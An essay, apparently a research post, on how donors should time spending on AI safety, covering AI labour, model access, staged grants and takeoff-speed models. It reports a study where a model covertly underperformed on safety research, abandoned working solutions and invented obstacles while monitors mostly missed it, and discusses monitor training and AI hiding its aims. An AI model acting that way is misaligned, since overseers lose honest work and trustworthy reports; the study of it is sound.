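In a draft that Forethought showed to Manifund and a few others, MacAskill suggested that a large donor give away 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund replied in August 2026 that 30% to 50% would be better. Averaged from then to the end of 2029, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the budget a year and Manifund's is between 9% and 15%. Cook's simulation, which did not include AI labour, favoured spending 4% to 6% of the remaining money each year.

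Much of the gap may come from how wealthy a donor each side has in mind. MacAskill thinks the good opportunities available now could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A donor with $20 billion who followed his advice would give about $300 million a year, enough to fund many of them. A donor with $1 billion, as in Manifund's example, would give only about $15 million a year. That would leave projects MacAskill considers good without funding, so she could reasonably give a much larger share of her wealth.

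MacAskill distinguishes ordinary donations from money spent now to help a donor give more, and more effectively, during the intelligence explosion. He thinks the second kind of spending will often be the best use of money, better than investing it. Manifund partly agrees but sees little difference between the two kinds, because an ordinary grant can also build an organisation that uses later money well.

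Manifund thinks donors could find far more to fund today. It gives the example of American elections, because the winners may govern during an intelligence explosion. It expects people to spend $20 billion on these elections in 2026 and probably much more in 2028. Money saved until after an election can't affect it. But Manifund also holds that a donor's effect depends on her share of the total spending. By that rule, a donor who added $1 billion to the $20 billion would have less than 5% of the influence.

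Manifund's objection to paying AI to solve alignment is more serious. MacAskill suggests that a donor could even "offload" the running of her foundation to an aligned AI. Manifund replies that handing an AI hundreds of billions of dollars for this work sounds like letting AI take over. The plan is circular if donors need trustworthy AI to do the research that makes AI trustworthy. They could avoid this by using AI that is weak enough for people to check, then using its results to make the next system safer. Someone would still have to pay for the checking methods before the main spending began.

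Mowshowitz takes a stronger view than Manifund in *AI #181* (2026). He thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible on making it go well. He argues that saved money would come too late, because people would already be dead or have lost, or would be winning with plenty of funding. He accepts that donors can hedge across possible futures and save for their own use, but he calls investing in AI to give later "a really bad bet", partly because it may speed AI up.

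These outcomes leave out the period before anyone has won or lost, which is when MacAskill wants to spend. If that period lasts a few weeks, Mowshowitz is right in practice, even if AI labour is cheap and good. If it lasts several years, a donor could spend a large fund in that time. Whether investing the fund would speed up AI depends on how she invests it. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, but strong demand for its shares makes it easier for the company to raise more.

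Small donors have less reason to wait, as MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge. A donor with $10,000 can give it all to the best project she knows, so a shortage of people to hire gives her no reason to wait for AI labour. Before Anthropic went public, Jeff Kaufman wrote in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that he should probably give more that year, because he expected donations to go further before money from Anthropic donors arrived. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder began supporting it.

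A donor who saves for years may also change her mind about what the money is for. MacAskill and Davidson discuss handing the fund irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This would protect her original aims but limit her freedom to act on what she learns, and that freedom is one of the main reasons for waiting. A constitution loose enough to allow for surprises could also let her successors abandon her aims.

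### Preventing a catastrophe or improving what follows

Much of the dispute depends on whether a donor cares more about preventing extinction or about making the future better if humanity survives. Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, explained in the comments on its forum copy that MacAskill thinks steering towards the best futures is worth more, because futures in which humanity survives vary widely in how good they are. A donor who agrees with him has more reason to save, because it may be clearer during the intelligence explosion how to influence the future.

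This effect can be strong on MacAskill's own estimates from January 2026, which put the value of a future without an AI takeover at about 4% to 7% of its potential, depending on when AI arrives. If such a future is worth 5%, raising that to 6% increases the expected value by a fifth, as much as raising the chance of survival from 75% to 90%. On Taylor's estimate of 27% for 2035, the same one-point improvement is worth only as much as raising the chance of survival from 75% to about 78%.

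The risk that everyone dies before the saved money is spent is a reason to give early only if the donor's aim is to prevent extinction, because an earlier gift might have done so. If her aim is to improve a future in which humanity survives, her gift would achieve nothing if humanity went extinct, whether she gave early or late.

Suppose one donor wants to improve the future and another wants to prevent a catastrophe. After accounting for investment returns, crowding by later donors and cheaper labour, waiting would let either donor do three times as much good, provided the money can still be used in time. Each should save if the chance of being able to use it in time is more than one in three. The first donor can estimate this chance by considering only futures where people survive, some of which may leave years for spending. The second has to consider scenarios where extinction is a real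 danger, which probably include the fastest and most chaotic ones. The same tenfold investment return could therefore persuade the first donor to save and the second to give now.

The commenter Denkenberger noticed that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast. Denkenberger would rather donors fund resilience well before AGI, because he expects the danger of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply close to its arrival. His examples are growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. Both have long lead times, and AI labour would do little to make the plants grow faster.

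### What AI researchers can do now

AI already does some research, but unevenly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models.

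The value of an AI worker can rise faster than its success rate, because people have to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an AI's attempt takes her one, and she redoes any task the AI gets wrong. If the AI succeeds 23% of the time, using it takes her 3.3 hours on average, which is longer than doing the task herself. At a 46% success rate, she spends 2.6 hours and saves 13% of her time. At 79%, she saves 46% of her time. A donor who waits a year for a modest improvement in reliability might get much more for her money, at least where checking is quick.

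OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. At that rate, $100 million would cover a year of AI use for about 170 researchers. Donors can therefore already spend large sums on AI labour if they can find enough people who know how to direct it.

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, which have checkable answers. If the trend continues, they will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by December 2027. This extrapolation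 is a reason to save, but it is weaker evidence about research whose results are hard to score.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to let AI check the work of other AI.

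Conceptual research may be even harder to buy. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found models much worse at it than he expected given how well they code. In subjects where he trusts his own judgement, he thought the models gave some answer instead of trying hard for a good one. There are signs of improvement, however. Mowshowitz reported in August 2026 that John Wentworth, who researches agent foundations, found that Claude had meaningfully sped up his work in the previous few months.

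A capable AI may also do worse work on safety than on other subjects. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) tested its GPT-6 Astra model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. On these tasks, a dollar spent on safety research would therefore have bought about five-eighths as much work as a dollar spent on capabilities research.

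The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and said that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a donor can't assume that the next model will be a better safety researcher just because it is more capable. Before spending most of her fund on AI labour, she would need ways to detect poor work, which people can develop now.

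### Access to models and computing power

A donor who saves money to buy AI labour also needs someone willing to sell it to her. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its new Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's own rules require much stricter security. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet the new controls. It planned to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still wanted to make Astra generally available and didn't want to keep powerful models for "a chosen few".

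So for a period, access to Astra depended on permission instead of price. OpenAI also reserves a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised users who apply through its programmes. A donor who wants AI to work on biodefence or information security, two of MacAskill's suggestions, may face the strictest limits, because the abilities needed for that work also help attackers. Her money would be worth more if she had already funded organisations that AI companies trust with restricted models.

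A short delay in access to new models need not ruin a donor's plan to save money for AI research labour. If outsiders get each model three months after the company that built it, and METR's trend holds, the longest tasks their models can handle will be about 56% as long as those the company's models can handle. With a delay of a year, that falls to 10%. A company that kept its best models to itself during an intelligence explosion could leave outside donors with models that were cheap but much too weak to study its latest systems.

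Computing power may also be scarce. James Tillman points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) that some models now keep improving when they use much more computing power on a task than they did in training. It might make sense to use 100 or even 10,000 times as much per task. He expects AI companies to spend huge sums this way as they race towards particular goals, such as finding more efficient machine-learning algorithms.

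A donor with more money could buy better answers from AI as well as more of them, which favours saving. But she would be bidding for the same chips as companies whose research could be worth trillions of dollars to them. Suppose better software lets an hour of computing do ten times as much research. A saved dollar then buys twice as much research as before if competition raises the price of that hour fivefold, but half as much if the price rises twentyfold. She could protect herself by holding shares in companies that supply computing power, or by reserving it in advance, provided the sellers keep their contracts in an emergency.

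Tillman also expects these gains to be largest where progress is easy to recognise step by step, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. A donor might be able to buy excellent results in information security long before a sound theory of how to align AI. Population ethics may be even harder to automate, because people disagree about what progress in it would look like.

### Learning to spend before the money is needed

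MacAskill worries that his whole argument might fail if giving well on a large scale requires learning from real results, one round after another. More thinking can't speed up that process. If the donor with $20 billion gives away $1 billion by the end of 2029 and the rest grows tenfold, she will have $190 billion. To spend it over two years, she would have to give $95 billion a year, more than 300 times her earlier rate. AI could read every application, but it could not tell her how projects of that size tend to go wrong, because nobody would have run any.

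*we need unhobbled donors* argues that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than by giving too late. Early donors can also shape which policies and ideas people take seriously, before competition for attention grows. Hobbhahn proposes grants for automated safety research that grow when a project shows that more computing power produces more safety, which would let donors start early without committing most of the money at once. The amounts below are his examples.

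| Stage | Grant | For computing and AI use | For staff and other costs | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | $5 million for a year | $3 million | $2 million | A measure of safety that rises with spending |
| Larger trial | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | Four more data points with little or no diminishing returns |
| Full scale | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | Continued good results, perhaps leading to $1 billion |

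The funder and the researchers agree in advance on what evidence would justify the next grant, so that a successful team can expand quickly. Hobbhahn thinks moving from the second stage to the third might take only a few months. In return for the money, the team would have to publish enough for others to copy its methods, and it might also help AI companies adopt them.

Funding projects in stages limits how much a donor loses on ideas that don't work. In an invented example, a donor funds twenty trials, of which four reach the second stage and two reach the third. She spends $372 million in total, including $254 million on the two projects that reach the third stage. Giving all twenty the full amount from the start would cost more than $2.5 billion. Funding in stages also lets her learn which methods turn money into useful research. MacAskill fears donors may not have time to learn this later.

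Hobbhahn considers monitoring and control the most obvious place to start. Researchers can plant failures in records of real AI work and train monitors to find them. They can also have one team of AI agents attack a system while another defends it, improving both in turn. He thinks such work could use millions of examples. He is much less sure how to automate conceptual alignment research, and expects many grants there to fail early. Progress in that area might also make AI better at research in general, so he would require grantees to be careful about publishing and to stop if they were helping capabilities more than safety.

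He has a stake in the proposal, since Apollo Research works on monitoring and is building a product around it. A more important problem is that a measure can rise without AI becoming safer. He suggests, for example, counting the distinct, badly misaligned "features" that researchers find inside a model, with a human expert judging whether they are serious and varied. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some idea. A commenter pointed out that even an aligned model would need features for bad behaviour to recognise it. An automated system could therefore find thousands of these without showing whether the model was dangerous.

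Hobbhahn accepts that people may end up gaming every measure, but replies that this would be useful evidence against a programme and a reason to stop it. That works if the funder can tell when a rising score has become meaningless, which may be hard if AI both produces the work and helps to judge it. She could keep some tests secret from the grantees, or pay an independent team to plant known flaws in a model and count how many the project finds.

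The commenter also argued that $100 million is so large a part of the field's funding that a project receiving it should remove a noticeable share of the total risk. That sum would be 5% to 7% of this year's funding of $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Another commenter feared that separate organisations would each pursue their own measure, and preferred open collaboration with universities, companies and independent researchers. A funder could partly address this concern by making several teams use the same hidden tests.

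Under a staged grant, a team that begins a one-year trial in December 2026 and needs three months for the second stage would receive its $100 million for computing in about March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist by then. Donors who want large projects ready in 2027 would have to shorten the first trial or fund teams that already have some of the evidence.

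## How a shorter takeoff moves spending earlier

If AI passes human level in 2027 and then takes years to go far beyond it, a $100 million grant that reaches a safety team in March 2028 would still be useful. If that takes only three months, the money comes too late. So even a donor who is sure when transformative AI will arrive needs a view on how long takeoff will last before deciding how much to save.

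### The argument from 2014

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord worked out what the speed of takeoff implies for work done beforehand. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades.

They thought that a slow takeoff could make safety work several times more valuable, because researchers could study the real systems, and that society might also do hundreds of times as much of it. A fast takeoff leaves little time to study those systems or expand the work, so most safety work will have been done in advance. They advised aiming today's research mainly at fast takeoffs, where it makes the most difference.

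Under the logarithmic rule, this argument can be strong. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, and people will do a hundred times as much safety work in total if takeoff is slow. An extra researcher-year today then raises the chance of success a hundred times as much if takeoff is fast. Weighted by probability, the fast case contributes 25 times as much to the expected value of that researcher-year as the slow case. If a slow takeoff brings only ten times as much work, the ratio falls to 2.5.

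Society might not react so strongly. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the scenario's biggest error was about public attention, because the survey the project had chosen to follow showed no rise. The forecasters still thought AI was a much more prominent subject than a year earlier. A commenter replied that governments and AI companies' staff had begun to take the risks seriously, but most of the public had not. If so, much of the extra work in a slow takeoff might come from governments and companies, even without a mass movement.

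Lifland expressed similar priorities. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk research, he said that slow takeoffs are plausible but feel less pressing because people can do something about them later.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord warned against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy for the whole field, because the strategy may change how fast takeoff will be. A researcher choosing a technical project can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, because her project hardly affects the speed. Their example was neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Its workings would be hard to understand, so anyone who takes a fast takeoff for granted should oppose it. But an AI that nobody can understand may also be bad at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Since they considered slow takeoffs much safer, they thought safety researchers should perhaps prefer this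 kind of AI.

A donor can make the same mistake by treating a three-month takeoff as fixed. She will then fund only preparations for it and overlook projects that might lengthen it to two years.

### A model with two windows

A small illustrative model shows how the length of the late window affects the best schedule. A donor divides a fixed budget between an early window that lasts T years and a late window that lasts τ years. She spends a share f of the budget at a steady rate in the early window and invests the rest, which grows by a factor G before she spends it in the late window. As in Cook and Corlouer's power law, research output per year is the spending rate raised to the power η. Early output is multiplied by n, the relevance factor, and late output is multiplied by A, which represents anything that makes late research more productive, such as AI labour.

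With a budget of 1, the two windows produce

Early output = n × T × (f/T)^η

Late output = A × τ × (G × (1 − f)/τ)^η

Total output is highest when moving a dollar from one window to the other would gain nothing. Setting the two marginal outputs equal gives

f/(1 − f) = (T/τ) × (n/A)^(1/(1−η)) × G^(−η/(1−η))

Under the first factor, other things being equal, the donor should spend at the same rate throughout, so a window twice as long gets twice the money. The second factor shifts money towards the window with the more valuable work. The third weakly favours saving. With η = 0.3, doubling the savings lowers the ratio of early to late spending by about a quarter.

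The table gives the early share of the budget for an early window of five years, with η = 0.3 and savings that double.

| Late window | n = 0.1, A = 1 | n = 0.5, A = 1 | n = 0.5, A = 2 | n = 0.5, A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.5% | 41% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 36% | 85% | 67% | 17% |

In every column, shortening the late window from two years to three months greatly raises the early share, because returns diminish as spending speeds up. Money that would have paid for two years of late work at a moderate pace must instead be spent in three months, and the last dollars achieve very little.

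The columns also differ a lot. Someone who holds Ord's 2014 view of early work (n = 0.1) should save most of her money even if the window lasts only three months, while someone who thinks today's work is half as valuable as late work should do so only if the window is long.

Cheaper AI labour raises the donor's output by less than the fall in price suggests. If late research labour becomes ten times cheaper, she can buy ten times as much, but at η = 0.3 this only doubles her output (10^0.3 is about 2), so the column for A = 2 applies. To reach A = 10 through price alone, labour would have to become about 2,000 times cheaper. MacAskill's case for saving depends more on AI workers who would raise η.

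The direction of the result does not depend on the exact value of η. At 0.6, the top of Cook's range, the early shares for n = 0.5 and A = 1 are 14% and 56%. At 0.1, the bottom of the range, they are 52% and 90%.

### What could weaken the result

The calculation changes only the length of the late window, but a faster takeoff might also make early work less relevant. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson warned that progress could speed up just as alignment methods that had seemed to work begin to fail, for instance because people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. If AI quickly passes the level at which researchers tested their methods, much of what they learned may no longer apply.

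If early work loses enough relevance, the shift toward earlier spending disappears. The three-month window is one-eighth as long as the two-year one, and 8^0.7 is about 4.3. If the fast takeoff also makes early work 4.3 times less relevant, so that n falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, the early share stays at 41%.

For work on institutions, the effect may be the opposite. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* points out that a slow takeoff gives AI that is not yet superhuman more time to transform the economy, society and perhaps especially AI research. A law or an organisation designed for today's world might then be irrelevant by the time it is needed. If n for such work is 0.25 in a slow takeoff and 0.5 in a fast one, the early share rises from 20% to 85%, a larger shift than in the basic model.

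Late research may also go fastest at the start of the window. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long developers should wait before releasing an AGI they have already built. He assumes that safety progress is very fast for weeks to months once researchers can study the real system, still fast for about a year after that, and slower from then on. If research follows this pattern, shortening the window removes the slowest period first, so less safety progress is lost than the reduction in time suggests.

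Suppose late work is three times as productive in the first three months as afterwards. With n = 0.5, the early share is then 32% for a two-year window and 53% for a three-month one, instead of 41% and 85%. Bostrom's rates are plausible assumptions, and they apply to people who can run experiments on the system itself. An outside team that still has to negotiate access may miss the most productive weeks.

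The argument for focusing on fast takeoffs fails if nothing can help in them, just as the argument for preparing for early arrival fails if nothing can help in that case. On Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve, a donor who believes the chance of success is 0.1% in a fast takeoff and 30% in a slow one should direct nearly all her effort at the slow case, even if she thinks the fast one is far more likely.

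A reader raised this point with Cotton-Barratt and Ord and linked to a curve on which extra work achieves most in the middle. Someone replied that the point should change the advice only modestly, because no argument about the difficulty of alignment is very robust. People who are that unsure should plot the curve against the logarithm of effort, and extra work then probably achieves more near the left, where people have done little, than in the middle.

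For example, suppose the odds of success equal the total number of researcher-years divided by 10,000. The chance is about 1% with 100 researcher-years and 50% with 10,000. One more researcher-year raises the chance about four times as much in the first case, because it is a much larger fraction of the total. So a 1% chance of success doesn't mean that more effort would be wasted. To conclude that it would be, the donor needs a specific reason to think that the first thousand researcher-years achieve nothing, such as a chain of experiments that can't fit into the time available.

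Spending earlier only partly offsets the research lost to a shorter window. With n = 0.5 and A = 1, the best schedule for a three-month window produces 40% less useful research than the best schedule for a two-year window. With n = 0.1, it produces 70% less.

By the same figures, a donor with n = 0.5 would need about five and a half times as much money to make up for a window of three months instead of two years. A realistic chance of lengthening the window, for example by funding the groundwork for an agreement to slow down, could therefore be worth more than a large increase in her research budget. This fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's first recommendation, which was to push towards slow takeoffs wherever possible.

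### Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm

In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, the late window begins with a fire alarm. The funder then learns exactly how far away AGI is and can spend part of her remaining money before it arrives. To set the window's length, they imagined that the leading company had built AGI but was holding it back for safety reasons, and asked how far behind a less careful rival would be. They guessed half a year, with a 90% interval from one month to two years.

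They compared three cases.

| Case | Money the funder can spend after the alarm | Gain over no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | None | – |
| Six months' notice | 10% | 36% |
| One year's notice | 20% | 56% |

These gains in U, the chance of success averaged over arrival dates, are large. For comparison, starting with 50% more money raised U by only 22% in another test.

The alarm raised the funder's early spending, although by the two-window model's reasoning, a chance to spend late should lead her to save more. Cook and Corlouer called this result "perhaps unexpected" but did not explain it. Their inputs suggest several reasons.

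They expected money to be nearly useless after the alarm. They set η at 0.05 for late research and 0.1 for late influence, against 0.3 and 0.2 in ordinary times. At those late values, spending ten times as much produces only 12% more research or 26% more influence. The funder gains from six more months of focused work, but modest savings are enough to get nearly all of that gain.

The cap on late spending also moves spending earlier. She can use only $1 or $2 of every $10 she still holds when the alarm sounds. Cook and Corlouer included the cap to account for investments that are hard to sell, slow transactions, and funders who suspect a false alarm.

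Early research also makes late research more productive. The model uses an exponent of 0.3 for this effect, so doubling the stock of research before the alarm raises late research output by 23%. A funder would need to increase late spending 64-fold to get the same gain with η at 0.05. The choice of 0.3 reflects an expectation that a few skilled researchers, perhaps inside the leading company, would do the last stage of work and build on whatever already existed.

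The S-shaped success curve probably adds to the effect. If late work raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, each unit of early preparation then adds nearly twice as much to that chance, because the curve is steeper at 20%.

Cook's later simulation supports the idea that the low returns on late spending matter. In that simulation, late spending had the same returns as ordinary spending, and he expected the alarm to lower the best early spending rate, as the two-window model predicts. So an alarm can move spending earlier or later, depending on how much money can buy after it sounds.

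The guess about late returns therefore needs examining, and Cook and Corlouer gave arguments on both sides. Late returns could be low because panic could waste effort, the useful work might happen only in secure laboratories, companies might distrust outsiders, and people who think AGI is near may care less about pay. They could be high because everyone would know what AGI looks like, funders could carry out a plan they had already refined, and some people would work harder. Cook and Corlouer advised users who expect a slow takeoff with highly capable AI tools to set the late returns to research high. MacAskill in effect does this when he argues for saving.

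The 36% and 56% are less reliable than they look because they depend on the unit of money, as a reader had noticed, and because they apply to a funder who recognizes the alarm immediately and without error. Real donors would have to judge from ambiguous news whether the late window had opened, and then agree on grants.

A delay matters much more when the window is short. Suppose a donor needs two months to recognise the situation and sign contracts. In the two-window model with n = 0.5, cutting a two-year window to 22 months raises the early share only from 41% to 43%, while cutting a three-month window to one month raises it from 85% to 94%. If she can arrange everything but the signature in advance, she recovers most of the lost time.

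### How long takeoff might last

The *AI 2027* scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland, a co-author, gave a median of two years for the same period and an 80th percentile of about ten, in an AXRP interview recorded some months before its release. He defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best human by twice as much as the best human surpasses the median human.

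Readers can easily misjudge his view of takeoff by comparing his forecast dates. At the time, his median date was 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI better than top experts at almost everything. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. The figures can differ because the time until an automated coder and the time from then until the stronger AI each have a small chance of being very long. The 1.25-year figure is the one a donor needs when planning for the late window.

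Forecasts of takeoff speed have since moved in both directions. *AI 2027* used separate models for the arrival of automated coding and for takeoff, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combined. In August 2026 the group updated the model to include the time developers need to retrain an AI system before they can benefit from better algorithms. This made takeoff somewhat slower in its simulations and very fast takeoffs less likely. New evidence also led Lifland to expect AI to improve slightly faster at research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, which would speed up takeoff. Halstead thought that automated research on computer hardware, which the model still omits, would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

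The group also said its forecasts assume developers go as fast as the technology allows. A donor who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore plan for a longer late window than the group forecasts.

Davidson expects a shorter burst. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Where AGI timelines go wrong*), Ord described Davidson's rule of thumb as about five years of AI progress in one year, followed by a plateau. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts larger effects on the rest of science, with AI systems doing research compressing decades of development into years or months.

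Davidson's 2023 talk contains a simple example of why these estimates vary so much. An AI system that does research writes one paper a month, and after three months its papers have improved the software enough to run two copies on the same chips. The next doubling takes four papers, but two copies write them in two months, so progress has sped up even though ideas have become harder to find. If that second doubling took eight papers instead, the two copies would need four months, and progress would slow down.

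The length of takeoff in this example depends heavily on how much harder each doubling is than the last. If every doubling takes a third more papers than the one before, the doublings take 3 months, 2 months, 1.3 months and so on, and in theory an unlimited number fit into nine months. If every doubling takes 90% more papers, they fit into five years. Above 100%, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Davidson cited an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition software, in which a second doubling of efficiency took slightly less than twice the effort of the first. That is close to the 100% threshold, where a small measurement error changes the length of takeoff by years. He also warned that the data were noisy and came from one narrow field.

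Real progress would stop at some limit, and it might depend on things that more AI researchers can't supply. Davidson thought the strongest objection to a fast takeoff was that AI research needs large computing experiments, which can take weeks or months. Economists had told him that such bottlenecks would limit the acceleration. On an extreme version of their view, progress could never become more than two or three times faster. He still considered a tenfold speedup in software progress possible. Later, in the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he accepted that he should be much more uncertain about the ultimate limits of software, which means giving more probability to very dramatic explosions.

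Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible enough to be one of the biggest issues in AI. AI has automated programming and simple experiments, but he sees little evidence that it can choose a research direction or invent a new kind of system. He doubts that anyone can work out the speed of an explosion from theory, since growth is exponential whether AI doubles in ability every week or every decade. He called the five years in Davidson's rule "just guesswork".

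Even a brief acceleration would worry him, because he expects AI to speed up capabilities research more than work on alignment or governance. In the two-window model, this means A is smaller than a general measure of AI's usefulness to researchers would suggest. A donor who sees AI triple the pace of capabilities research can't assume that her grants will buy three times as much safety work.

None of these forecasters estimates the late window itself, which may close well before takeoff ends. Ord defines transformative AI partly as AI capable of taking over the world, and treats its arrival as the deadline for alignment. But he thinks even a superintelligent system might need between six months and twenty years to become good at senior jobs, because it would lack experience and relationships. That lag would leave more time to adapt the economy and the law, but it would help less with alignment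 if the system could already hide its aims from the people testing it.

If the late window lasts as long as takeoff, the estimates give very different spending schedules in the two-window model. The table keeps the five-year early window and sets A = 1.

| Late window | Estimate of that length | Early share, n = 0.5 | Early share, n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Minimum in a quarter of Halstead's simulations | 73% | 22% |
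| 1 year | *AI 2027* scenario | 58% | 12% |
| 2 years | Lifland's median | 41% | 6.5% |
| 10 years | Lifland's 80th percentile | 12% | 1.4% |

The early window may be much shorter than five years. If near-transformative AI is one year away and savings grow at the same yearly rate, a donor with n = 0.5 should spend 15% of her budget in that year if the late window lasts two years, and 58% if it lasts three months. Both shares are smaller than the 41% and 85% for a five-year wait, because she has less time to use the money well. But her yearly spending rises from about 8% to 15% of her budget in the first case and from about 17% to 58% in the second.

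A funder can limit her losses without deciding which forecaster is right. With five years to go and n = 0.5, she loses about 9% of the research she could have had if she prepares for a two-year window and it lasts three months. She loses about 10% if she prepares for three months and the window lasts two years. If she spends 65% of her budget early, she loses only 2% to 3% in either case.

She loses more if she can't use the window at all. The leading company might keep its best models to itself, or the window might close before anyone outside noticed it. All the money she had saved for the window would then be wasted. Compared with spending everything early, she would lose 12% of the research if she had already spent 65% of her budget, and 24% if she had spent 41%. If she had spent only 2.5% because she expected two years of AI labour with A = 10, she would lose about two-thirds.
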